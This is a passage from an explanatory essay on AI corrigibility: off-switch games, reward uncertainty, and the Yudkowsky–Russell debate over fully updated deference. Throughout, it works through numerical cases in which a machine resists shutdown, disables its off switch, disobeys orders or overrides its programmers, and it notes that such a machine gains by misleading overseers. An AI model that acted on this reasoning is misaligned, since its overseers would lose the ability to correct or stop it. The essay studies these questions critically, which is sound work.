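Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior should overrule people when they are probably mistaken. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers the job of specifying the reward function correctly, and specifying a good prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. If the prior is strange, the robot's confident refusals may look terrible to everyone else. Neth applies this to Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would turn the sky orange. Because the change would be permanent,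 a single failure to ask would be enough to cause lasting harm.

Neth's other objection is that some machines might not value learning in the first place:

- Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows one may avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who developed a theory of this kind, argues that such theories describe many people better than expected utility does, so designers might want machines that share this attitude.
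- An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, and that dislikes ambiguity, may also turn down free information.
- An agent may doubt that it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and so is approximating it. Neth cites a proof that any nonzero probability of updating wrongly creates *some* situation in which maximising expected utility means refusing free information.

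These arguments show that the guarantee has exceptions, but not how common they are. Neth replies that misleading signals, at least, are widespread, and that supporters of assistance games need to argue that failures would be rare. How much any of these imperfections matters depends on Δ. A one-in-a-million chance of an updating error that loses 10 doesn't change the decision when asking is expected to gain 8, but it is enough to rule out asking when the expected gain is 0.0000018.

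### Keeping the robot uncertain on purpose

If deference fades as the robot's beliefs narrow, a designer might try to keep them wide by overstating the noise in the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful. The loss arises because a human with an off switch can only reject a bad proposal. Suppose Rob has a hundred hotels to choose from and discounts most of what Alice has told it about her taste. Rob will ask before booking but tend to propose the wrong hotels, and each refusal yields 0 rather than a better hotel. If the human is fallible, the robot also loses value by sometimes deferring when the human is more likely to be wrong than it is.

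The method also doesn't make uncertainty last. If the robot assumes that the variance of the noise is 100 times its true value, the robot's standard deviation will be about ten times as large as it should be after any given number of observations, but it will still shrink like 1/√n. Δ will still fall to the value in the last row of the table, though only after 100 times as many observations. To keep Δ above a fixed level forever, the designer would have to keep increasing the assumed noise, which amounts to stopping the robot from learning.

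### Obedience over many rounds

The off-switch game lasts for one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated version in which the human gives an order in every round and the robot decides whether to follow it. The orders are the robot's evidence about the reward function it shares with the human. The paper defines *obedience* as the probability that the robot follows an order.

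The robot that earns the most reward provably follows every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. With such a human, the robot's posterior contains only reward functions under which every order so far, including the latest, was the best one available. However confident the robot becomes, it still obeys, because it never expects another action to be better than the one ordered.

If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot gets more reward than one that always obeys, and it does so by sometimes disobeying. As its estimate of the reward function converges on the truth, it follows an order only when the order is optimal. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that chose among ten actions, each described by ten features, and acted on the reward function that best fitted the human's orders. Its rate of obedience fell over the rounds until it matched the share of orders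 that were optimal. When the human made more mistakes, the robot eventually gained more by disobeying, but it took longer to learn because the orders carried less information.

If the robot's model is right, this loss of obedience is good for the human, since the robot refuses only the orders that would have turned out worse. But when the model left out some of the features the human cared about, the robot obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. Extra, irrelevant features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient, and it still reached the maximum reward in the end.

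Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders without question and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received. A robot of the type they simulated would nearly always have obeyed if it had the right features. If the robot often would not have obeyed, its model is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, this check helped the robot when features were missing and did no harm when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide which orders to follow, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

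### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In all of these models, the human knows at least as much about the situation as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but still assumes that asking is free, the human is perfectly rational, and both players want the same thing.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code for the job is the legacy type, made for 1.0, or the modern type, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

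| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human's best rule is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the human follows the same rule and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of strategies, and in it the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time.

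The assistant in this example runs legacy code even though it gives the code an even chance of failing. It acts alone because the possible loss is small and because the human, who can't see the code, would block it in the case where it works. The assistant would still act alone if its uncertainty never went away.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between those extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the file example with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human sees only the first digit, the assistant does best by always waiting, for an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the full version number, the assistant does best by waiting on only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff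 rises to 4/3.

Communication has similar effects. An assistant that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more possible message can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring. These examples are constructed, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Assistance games that researchers have solved

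Recent work on solving assistance games offers some indirect evidence about deference. In *AssistanceZero*, a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft with an assistant that can't see the plan. A neural network uses the person's actions to predict how likely each type of block is at every position, and the assistant chooses its moves based on these predictions. When the assistant had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. Sixteen participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

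This shows that an assistant can treat a correction as evidence about the goal and apply it more widely, even in a complicated environment. But the assistant had no off switch, and the experiments did not measure whether corrections had less effect once it became confident in its predictions. During development, the researchers also tried rewarding a simpler assistant only for its own moves. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting. The shared reward removes that motive, however uncertain the assistant is.

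*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* examines confidence more directly. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are in place, and the human will add the third and the robot the fourth. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot that treats this as an ordinary building move learns little from it, since someone building B might have done the same. If its prior for A was 0.25, its posterior can't rise above 0.4, however rational it assumes the human is. So it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape, which the human could not have prevented with any move.

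A robot that treats the move as a deliberate signal does much better. It reasons that a human who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion. As the assumed rationality of the human increases, the robot's posterior for A approaches 1 from any prior that doesn't rule A out. The robot is corrigible in the paper's sense because the human can steer it to either goal. Its corrigibility comes from understanding how people communicate rather than from remaining uncertainty, since it is practically certain after one move. The result doesn't cover a human who changes their mind or who put the block in the wrong place.

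The assistant in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* keeps responding to the human for a different reason, which is that the human's preference can change in every round. The assistant therefore learns which response to give to each human action instead of one fixed reward function. Over many rounds, the two earn on average at least about 63 percent of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

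*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command to an assistance game. The human sends the command along with information about their preferences. The design requires, among other things, that preferences about outcomes and about shutdown should not depend on each other.

In the original off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn about the reward from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

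## The argument that a fully updated machine stops deferring

A well-known objection to reward uncertainty starts with a robot that disables its off switch, learns what it needs from other sources and then acts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website for technical explanations. A machine is *fully updated* when it has taken in all the evidence about the reward that is worth gathering. Yudkowsky argues that such a machine has no further reason to defer, and that a machine that expects to become fully updated already has a reason to resist shutdown.

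The argument for resistance has five premises:

1. The machine chooses whatever has the highest expected value under its current beliefs about the true reward function.
2. People's behaviour depends on the true function, so it carries information about it.
3. The machine can get this information without accepting shutdown, at a cost smaller than the benefit.
4. With the information, the machine can achieve more than people would achieve without the machine.
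5. The machine can foresee all of this.

Resistance would do people little harm if the machine ended up with the right function. To show that resistance is dangerous, Yudkowsky needs a sixth premise, that the function the machine settles on will be far from what people want.

### Why shutdown looks attractive at first

Yudkowsky begins with the case for deference. The machine gives a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No outcome is close to optimal under all three. The machine also believes that people act at least roughly on the true function, so if U₂ is true, they pursue something that turns out fairly well under U₂.

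Suppose the machine manages a large piece of derelict land. Under U₁ people want offices there, under U₂ a wetland, and under U₃ housing. The machine considers U₁ the most likely and starts building offices, and its programmers move to press the shutdown button. They would be unlikely to do that if they wanted offices, so the machine rules out U₁ and assigns a probability of one half to each of the other two functions.

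The result is worth 100 under the true function if the machine builds what people want, and −40 if it builds the wrong thing. A compromise, with housing on one half and a wetland on the other, is worth 40 either way. If the machine shuts down, people build what they want with less skill, and the result is worth 60.

At this point the machine has five policies. It can carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, compromise between U₂ and U₃, or shut down. In general, it prefers shutdown to the compromise when

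½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃),

where c is the compromise and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes that people would reach in the two cases. Here the left side is 40 and the right side is 60, so the machine shuts down. It does so even though people are worse builders, because they know what to build.

Uncertainty between reward functions leads the machine to accept shutdown only if compromises between those functions score poorly. In Yudkowsky's counterexample, one function counts paperclips and the other counts staples. A universe filled half with each would probably score better on average than anything people would plausibly do, so the machine would not shut down.

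A machine usually has more reason to accept shutdown when it is considering more candidate reward functions. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post about the dispute between Yudkowsky and Russell's research centre at Berkeley. If a million functions are equally likely and whatever satisfies one has no value under the others, a guess is worth a millionth of the maximum on average, and even very clumsy people could do better.

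### The sixth policy

Yudkowsky then adds another option, in which the machine resists shutdown, gathers evidence until it knows which function is true, and acts on that function. If the learning reduces the payoff by 5, this option is worth 95.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the offices | −40 |
| Build the wetland | 30 |
| Build the housing | 30 |
| Compromise | 40 |
| Shut down | 60 |
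| Resist, learn, then build | 95 |

Shutdown beats the first four policies, but resisting beats shutdown by 35. For shutdown to be the best policy, the penalty for learning would have to exceed 40, or the machine would have to be barely better than people at building. In Neth's terms, the machine learns from people without deferring to them.

A long list of candidate functions no longer helps much. With a million of them, a guess is nearly worthless, but twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions could identify the right one. The machine can then build what people want, and the result is worth 100, as before.

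*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that deference therefore depends on where else the machine can get its information, as well as on how well its uncertainty is calibrated. Getting information from other sources could harm people. Davis (2026), in *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment*, imagines a very powerful machine that takes its creators' brains apart to find out how they would answer every possible question.

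Designers could not keep the machine deferring just by making the true reward function impossible to observe. The machine leaves the decision about the land to people only because it thinks their behaviour depends on what they want, and if it does, the machine can learn what they want by watching them. If their behaviour revealed nothing, the machine would gain nothing by deferring and would act on an average over the reward functions it could not tell apart.

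Shutdown might also be worth more than 60, because people could repair the machine and switch it on again. If the machine expected the repaired version to achieve 97, it would prefer shutdown to the 95 it could get by resisting. But it would expect this only if it thought the repair would fix something its own learning would not. A machine that trusts its prior and its way of updating has little reason to think so.

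### Why the machine would resist before it has learned

The sixth policy is already the best one on the first day, when each function still has a probability of one third. Although the machine, like any Bayesian, can't predict which function it will end up believing in, it can predict that it will then prefer building to shutting down, because building is worth 95 and shutting down 60 under all three functions.

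Yudkowsky argues that if people can predict that the machine will want to run things without interference once it has seen all the evidence, a machine that is at least as good at forecasting can predict this too. A Bayesian that can foresee a change of mind makes the change immediately. So he expects the machine to be exactly as corrigible as one that started with the final function as a fixed goal.

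That is right about the direction of the incentive, but the machine that is still learning would differ from the other by asking questions and putting off building. Its incentive to disable the switch may also be small. If there is a 10 percent chance that people will press the button before it has finished learning, leaving the switch alone loses 0.1 × 35 = 3.5 on average. If disabling the switch would lose more than that, for instance because people would notice and fight back, the machine does better to leave it alone. Arbital allows for a similar exception, in which the outcome people want is so close to the machine's own goal that a fight would lose more than it gained.

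This limits the argument more for weak machines than for strong ones. If a machine could disable its off switch easily and without being noticed, even a slight chance of shutdown would make doing so worthwhile.

### When learning stops

A machine can be fully updated and still have serious doubts. Suppose it assigns a 90 percent probability to people wanting a wetland and 10 percent to their wanting housing. If building what they want is worth 100 and building the wetland when they want housing is worth −40, then building the wetland has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 = 86. A perfectly reliable answer would raise this to 100, so it is worth 14. If getting that answer requires a survey that costs 20, the machine will build the wetland at once, despite a one-in-ten chance that people want housing.

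Weaker evidence may be worth nothing even when it is free. Suppose a survey is impossible, and the only evidence is a free clue that points to the right function 75 percent of the time. If it points to housing, the machine's probability for the wetland function falls from 90 to 75 percent. Building the wetland is then worth 65, still more than the 60 from shutting down. The machine has no reason to look at the clue, because it would build the wetland whatever the clue showed. Two independent clues would be worth having, because if both pointed to housing, the two functions would be equally likely and the machine would do better to shut down.

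The machine starts to prefer building the wetland over shutting down even earlier, once it is more than about 71 percent sure that people want one. At 75 percent, it would override its programmers despite a one-in-four chance of being wrong, even if it could never learn anything more. The threshold is this low because the machine is much better at building than people are. If people could achieve 95 on their own, the threshold would be about 96 percent.

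Some advocates of reward uncertainty expect an uncertain machine to act conservatively until it knows more. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* that this intuition is about how much information the machine expects to gain, rather than how uncertain it is. Cohen measures this expected gain by the relative entropy between the machine's beliefs some steps from now and its beliefs today, averaged over what it might observe.

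The amount a machine expects to learn about its reward function from each new observation eventually goes to zero. If it starts with three equally likely functions, it can expect to learn at most about 1.6 bits about which is true over its whole life, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If it learns quickly, it learns most of this early.

Even expected information gain can overstate a machine's reason to listen. The machine deciding whether to build housing on the derelict land might expect to learn a lot about which front doors people like, but that wouldn't help it decide.

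Cohen wants the machine to understand the true function well by the time it stops learning. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answers that it doesn't need to know enough to find the best possible policy. For example, it would be fine if a household robot never worked out the ideal cleaning schedule, as long as it cleaned fairly regularly. Stopping early is therefore harmless when the remaining errors are small, but the machine judges whether they are small using its own estimate of how much each error matters.

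### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

Alexander's post contains the most direct exchange between the two sides. It opens with a short comic dialogue about a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its best guess is blue. When people try to shut it down, they argue that if they stay in charge, the universe will at least contain plenty of the right colour. The machine asks what their favourite colour is, hears that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. One question was enough to resolve its uncertainty about the colour, and it was never uncertain about whether to make paperclips.

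One of Russell's objections to the post concerned Alexander's claim that nobody knows how to make a modern AI system play an assistance game. Russell answered that this applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that designers can program directly. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, already contains an old-fashioned search through possible moves. Yudkowsky accepted that people can train systems to pursue simple goals in well-defined environments, but replied that a designer who wants a system to make real paperclips can so far only reward it for what its camera shows. This dispute is about whether anyone could build a machine that plays an assistance game, whereas the argument about deference assumes that someone has built one.

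Alexander had also written that assistance games only move the problem up a level, because designers no longer have to specify what people want but still have to specify the rules for working it out. Russell replied that computer science makes progress this way. A programmer who is asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, and who writes an algorithm and proves it correct, has done much more than restate the problem.

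Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But nobody knows such a rule, and knowing one would not make the machine correctable. A perfect rule would produce what MIRI calls an aligned *sovereign*, a machine that does what is best for people and does not let them stop it. If the designers had left out a line of code, the machine would not let them add it later.

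Russell replied, on the off switch itself, that the machine's beliefs start out broad and converge gradually, and that in the meantime it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe. Continuing to observe is also an action, so the machine can propose it and let a human refuse. Russell saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, for example by blocking a railway line or using up scarce resources, the machine has the usual reason to let people stop it.

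We can test this reply by calculating the incentive to defer, Δ. In the derelict land example, the machine is certain that continuing is worth 35 more than shutting down. If the human never errs, Δ is zero. If there is a 10 percent chance that the human presses the shutdown button anyway, Δ is −3.5, and the machine does better by disabling the button.

Suppose, as Russell does, that observing might do harm that only the human can see. There is a 5 percent chance that carrying on leaves people 100 worse off than shutdown, and otherwise it leaves them 35 better off. A human who always catches the harm prevents an expected loss of 5. If the human also presses the button in 10 percent of the harmless cases, these mistakes lose about 3.3 in expectation. Δ is then about 1.7, so the machine leaves the button alone. But if the machine learns enough about railways and resources to reduce the chance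 of hidden harm to 1 percent, the human prevents an expected loss of only 1 and the mistakes lose about 3.5, so the machine should disable the button.

Russell is therefore right that a machine may have a reason to accept a veto on making an observation if it is unsure whether doing so is safe. Yudkowsky answered that the machine will stop exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, and that it will defend itself before then because it can predict this. In the example, his answer holds once the remaining chance of unseen harm is small compared with the chance of a mistaken shutdown.

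Alexander did not take a side, but he thought the main question was whether the machine could end up with a wrong picture of human values that nobody can correct. Russell thought this could happen only if the designers made an obvious error. He argued that a machine could become completely certain of a very bad function only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except paperclips in one of three colours. Even a prior that excluded the true function might do little harm. If it included one close enough that maximising it gave people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than by their own efforts.

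Yudkowsky answered that the machine need not be certain of anything. MIRI is concerned with the point at which gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile. Yudkowsky expects that, under any rule anyone knows how to state, the machine's average over the remaining functions would by then be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

Both claims are too strong. A prior that includes the truth does not rule out false confidence, because the machine may misread the evidence. The robot that treated a month's supply of oat milk as thirty separate choices did so even though its prior included both possible tastes. Shah makes the same point more generally in a comment on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, saying that designers must choose the probability of a behaviour given a utility function, and that no fact about the world guarantees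 they have chosen correctly.

Yudkowsky's claim covers every rule that anyone could now write down, and the exchange contains no proof of it. Arbital's support for the claim is that, as of 2017, critics had quickly found a fatal flaw in every formal proposal for such a rule. That is good evidence that the problem is hard, but it does not show how far from human values the next proposal would end up, or whether the error would be catastrophic or merely annoying.

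### Vendrov's defence and Christiano's answer

In Yudkowsky's example, none of the three candidate functions is exactly what people want, so the machine could never learn the true one. Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher who defended reward uncertainty, regards this faulty prior as a separate problem, since any supporter of the approach would agree that the prior must include the true function.

Suppose the machine refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than people under every candidate reward function. If it is right, the refusal is in people's interest, because shutdown would leave them with less of what they themselves want. If it is wrong, it has made a factual error. On this view, the problem should fade as machines improve, because more capable machines should make fewer such errors.

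Vendrov acknowledges that developers may select machines more for effective action than for accurate beliefs, so a very capable machine could still be badly mistaken. A bug in the code could also spoil its reasoning, though almost any design carries that risk.

Vendrov therefore accepts that the machine will resist and denies only that the function it settles on must be far from what people want. The reply about errors of fact works for some mistakes, because a more capable machine will be better at predicting what people say, do and regret. But if its rule for turning behaviour into reward is wrong, better predictions won't reveal the error, because the machine uses that same rule to judge which results are good.

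The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered that Vendrov had set aside the problem that people want corrigibility to solve. Many researchers doubt that anyone will find a method of learning values that gives the right answer even with unlimited data. They want machines to accept correction so that no such method is needed. Christiano takes the argument about full updating to show that reward uncertainty can't remove that need, because once the machine has seen all the evidence, its behaviour depends on whether the learning method was right.

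Christiano and Vendrov agree on most of the logic, including that a good outcome requires a sound way of learning values. Vendrov concludes that critics should criticize that requirement directly, while Christiano concludes that reward uncertainty does not reduce the main difficulty.

Christiano sees room for optimism if the limit of full information is far away. After a discussion with Russell, Christiano understood him to hope that cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that the best available model of human values is always good enough for the machines that exist at the time. Christiano finds this plausible mainly as a stopgap, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. But a machine may reach the relevant limit before it has unlimited data, because it stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering.

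Russell wants designers to make sure that the truth is among the machine's hypotheses and to let the machine add features it had missed. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a 2019 review of Russell's book by a researcher who had spent two summers at his centre, objects that such a machine, even with a sound prior, could work out how a person would act in every situation, update on that, and then accept no more corrections. The reviewer grants that this might be fine for someone who is really confident in the inference, but says the approach seems to require getting many components right enough, including the model of human error and even the machine's idea of which object in the world is the human.

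### If the prior is right, and if it is wrong

If the prior includes the true function and the machine reads the evidence correctly, resisting shutdown leads to an outcome worth 95 to people, while shutdown would have led to one worth 60. The argument therefore shows that people lose the ability to stop the machine, but not that they are worse off. Shah, who does not find the argument very compelling as an objection, calls the result "aligned but not corrigible" and says that maximising expected utility would seem fine in this case. This does not settle whether people should accept such a machine.

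The same reasoning is dangerous if the prior is wrong. Suppose the derelict land is an old burial ground, and people want it left alone. The machine's prior allows only for people wanting offices, a wetland or housing. When people protest about the offices, it concludes that they want one of the other two. It studies people further, settles on housing and expects an outcome worth 95. By people's standards, building there is worth −200, while shutdown would have been worth 60.

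The machine's calculation is the same in both cases. It compares 95 with 60 and resists, and its remaining uncertainty about wetlands and housing does not indicate that the answer is something else. Yudkowsky concludes that a fully updated machine with the wrong final function has the same incentives as one that started with a wrong fixed goal. It benefits from avoiding shutdown, stopping people from changing its program, and misleading them about what it is doing. It also has a reason to stop them from replacing its prior, since a different prior would lead it to a different function.

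The designers, unlike the machine, can consider that the prior may be wrong. If the alternative is to leave the machine off, which is worth 60, they should switch it on only if they are more than about 88 percent sure that its prior is right. If they could build a machine that always accepts shutdown, and they pressed the button only when the prior was wrong, they would get 60 in that case and 95 otherwise. They would then not need to be sure about the prior before switching it on.

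The machine could share this reasoning only if it believed it might still be wrong after taking everything into account, including people's attempts to stop it. Ordinary updating works against that belief, because when the machine sees someone reach for the button, it revises its beliefs and then trusts the revised ones.

Arbital compares the necessary self-doubt to a puzzle from decision theory called Death in Damascus. A traveller must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts choices extremely well, has announced that whichever city the traveller chooses will be fatal. A corrigible machine would need a similar belief about its own conclusions, except that choosing shutdown would escape the prediction. Decision theories differ on what the traveller should do, and Yudkowsky is not sure that designers could adapt the reasoning from any of them.

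## Uncertainty that no evidence can remove

The argument that a fully updated machine stops deferring assumes that people's behaviour reveals enough to determine what they want. Often it doesn't, as with the owners who behave the same way whether they drink coffee for the taste or for the caffeine. So some doubt can remain even when the machine applies Bayes' rule correctly. It is less clear that this doubt gives the machine a reason to defer.

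### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

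R lists the reward for each state, γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of each next state under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that someone following the policy can expect from each state. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy leads to better states on average. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero for any policy, so all behaviour is optimal. Seeing an owner make coffee every morning therefore can't rule out that the owner is indifferent to every outcome.

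A Bayesian robot can usually dismiss the possibility that its owner has no preference. An indifferent owner would presumably take each carton of milk about half the time. On the robot's earlier assumptions, thirty mornings of oat milk in a row are about 5,600 times as probable if the owner prefers oat milk as if the owner is indifferent. A reward of zero is consistent with every behaviour but makes none more likely than another. The robot's doubt can last only if two reward functions give the same probability to everything it might see.

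Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward function that have this effect. The best known is *potential shaping*:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and Φ any function of the state that is zero where the process ends. In the sum of discounted rewards along a course of action, the extra terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which no action can change.

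Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 1 when there are freshly ground beans on the counter and 0 otherwise. Potential shaping then moves the owner's reward from drinking coffee to grinding the beans.

| Step | Loves drinking | Loves grinding |
|---|---|---|
| Grinding the beans | 0 | 0.9 |
| Brewing and drinking | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving the ground beans for one step | 0 | −0.1 |
| Throwing the ground beans away | 0 | −1 |

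Both owners get a total of 0.9 from grinding and then brewing, because the drinker's reward comes one step later and so counts for less. Both lose 0.1 if they leave the ground beans for a step, and 0.19 if they throw them away and start again. Even if they sometimes make mistakes, they will make the same ones equally often.

Another change, *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If a bakery's surprise bag is equally likely to contain an almond or a chocolate croissant, someone who values each at 1 will buy it as often as someone who values one at 2 and the other at 0.

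The ambiguity is greater if the person never makes mistakes, because their behaviour then shows only which actions are best. If they always choose coffee over tea, coffee might be worth slightly more to them or vastly more. How often they choose tea by mistake can indicate the size of the difference, provided people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons with this kind of error carry more information about the reward than perfect comparisons do.

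They also point out that ambiguity is harmless when every remaining candidate leads to the same result. A robot that wants the best policy for the coffee routine can use either column of the table. For most kinds of data they study, the candidates that remain after unlimited observation share an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same.

### When the human may be irrational

These results assume that the robot knows how the owner's reward leads to behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

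Any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner. For example, a planner might ignore the reward and always make coffee. There is also a reversed version of every explanation. Define −p as the planner that does for each reward function what p would do for its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

An owner who loves coffee and chooses well acts exactly like one who hates coffee and reliably picks the worst drink available.

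Suppose the kitchen robot is 99 percent sure that its owner chooses the preferred drink nine times in ten, but allows a 1 percent chance that the owner chooses it only one time in ten. The robot starts out considering coffee and tea equally likely to be the preferred drink, and the owner makes coffee on nine mornings in ten. This behavior fits a coffee lover who usually chooses well and a tea lover who usually chooses badly equally well. The robot's probability that the owner prefers coffee will therefore rise toward 0.99 but never pass it. Cromwell's rule alone could not set this permanent ceiling on the robot's confidence.

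Watching the owner in other situations would not help, since the tea lover might choose badly everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this differs from the ambiguities Amin and Singh studied. They also cite a worst-case theorem. If a machine assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### What simplicity can settle

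When two theories make the same predictions, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as relativity predicts. No data will ever change their relative probability, but physicists can make the same predictions with either. With preferences, the choice matters because a machine that maximises a reward function R will act very differently from one that maximises −R.

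Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A prior that favours short programs can assign low probability to elaborate explanations, such as that an owner prefers coffee until the 5,000th morning and tea from then on. But it barely separates an explanation from its reverse, because turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only a few more symbols. If the reversal adds ten bits, and the prior halves with each bit, the odds between them are 1,024 to 1 and stay there. The shorter explanation also may not be the true one.

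Some of the simplest explanations of the owner's behaviour are absurd. The owner might be perfectly rational and want only to do whatever they do. They might be perfectly irrational and want the opposite, or want nothing and act from habit. Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A reasonable explanation needs many details about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable explanation is always more complex than the absurd ones. This part of their argument is informal, but if they are right, a preference for simplicity makes a machine favour the wrong explanation.

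They conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions* about what people probably want or what counts as a mistake, which it could not learn from observation alone. People rely on similar shared assumptions when they judge each other. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two examples. Someone who drinks coffee every day may want to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. Someone who avoids heroin would probably want more after trying it, so a machine with different assumptions about human error might infer that avoiding heroin is the mistake.

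The kitchen robot's assumption that people take the drink they prefer nine times in ten is normative too. The robot can learn which drink the owner prefers if the designer holds this assumption fixed, but some doubt will always remain if the designer also allows for the reverse, that people take the drink they like less nine times in ten.

### Permanent doubt gives no reason to ask

Suppose a machine assigns a probability P(θ) to each reward function R_θ, and no evidence could ever change these probabilities. Each outcome o of a plan a must then be equally probable under every θ, or seeing the outcome would be evidence. The plan's expected value is

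Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_o P(o | a) R_θ(o)

= Σ_o P(o | a) R̄(o), where R̄(o) = Σ_θ P(θ) R_θ(o).

The second line only changes the order of the sums. R̄ is a single, fixed reward function, so the machine ranks its plans exactly as if it were certain that R̄ was the true reward. Russell concedes this result for machines that can receive no further evidence.

The robot whose confidence stops at 0.99 makes coffee, because coffee has an average reward of 0.99 and tea 0.01. Asking would not help if the tea lover answers questions as badly as they choose drinks, since both possible owners would say "coffee" equally often. An off switch has the same problem if the human is equally likely to press it under every candidate reward. The press is then no more informative than the lightning in the off-switch game, and Δ cannot be positive.

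It is therefore hard to make a machine defer to people permanently by keeping it in doubt about its reward function. When a machine is unsure between two reward functions, people's answers may be more probable under one than under the other. Asking is then informative, and enough answers will make the machine confident or leave it with no question worth asking. If the answers are equally probable under both, the doubt can last forever, but asking does nothing to reduce it.

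Permanent doubt can still make a machine careful. If the robot with the box of old letters can never reduce a 2 percent probability that the owner treasures them, throwing them out has an expected value of 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so the robot leaves the box alone. But it isn't deferring to the owner. It would leave the box alone even if the owner told it to throw the letters out, because by assumption the order carries no information about whether they matter.

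The average also depends on the scale of each reward function, which behaviour may not reveal. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change which actions are best, so we cannot tell from perfect choices whether tea is worth 1 or 200 to a tea lover. If the robot is 0.99 confident that the person prefers coffee, it makes coffee if the value is 1, but makes tea if it is 200, because tea's average reward is then 2. Amin and Singh rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1, which is harmless when the aim is to identify one of them. When the functions are averaged, rescaling them this way amounts to assuming that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally under every candidate.

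### Doubt that makes no difference

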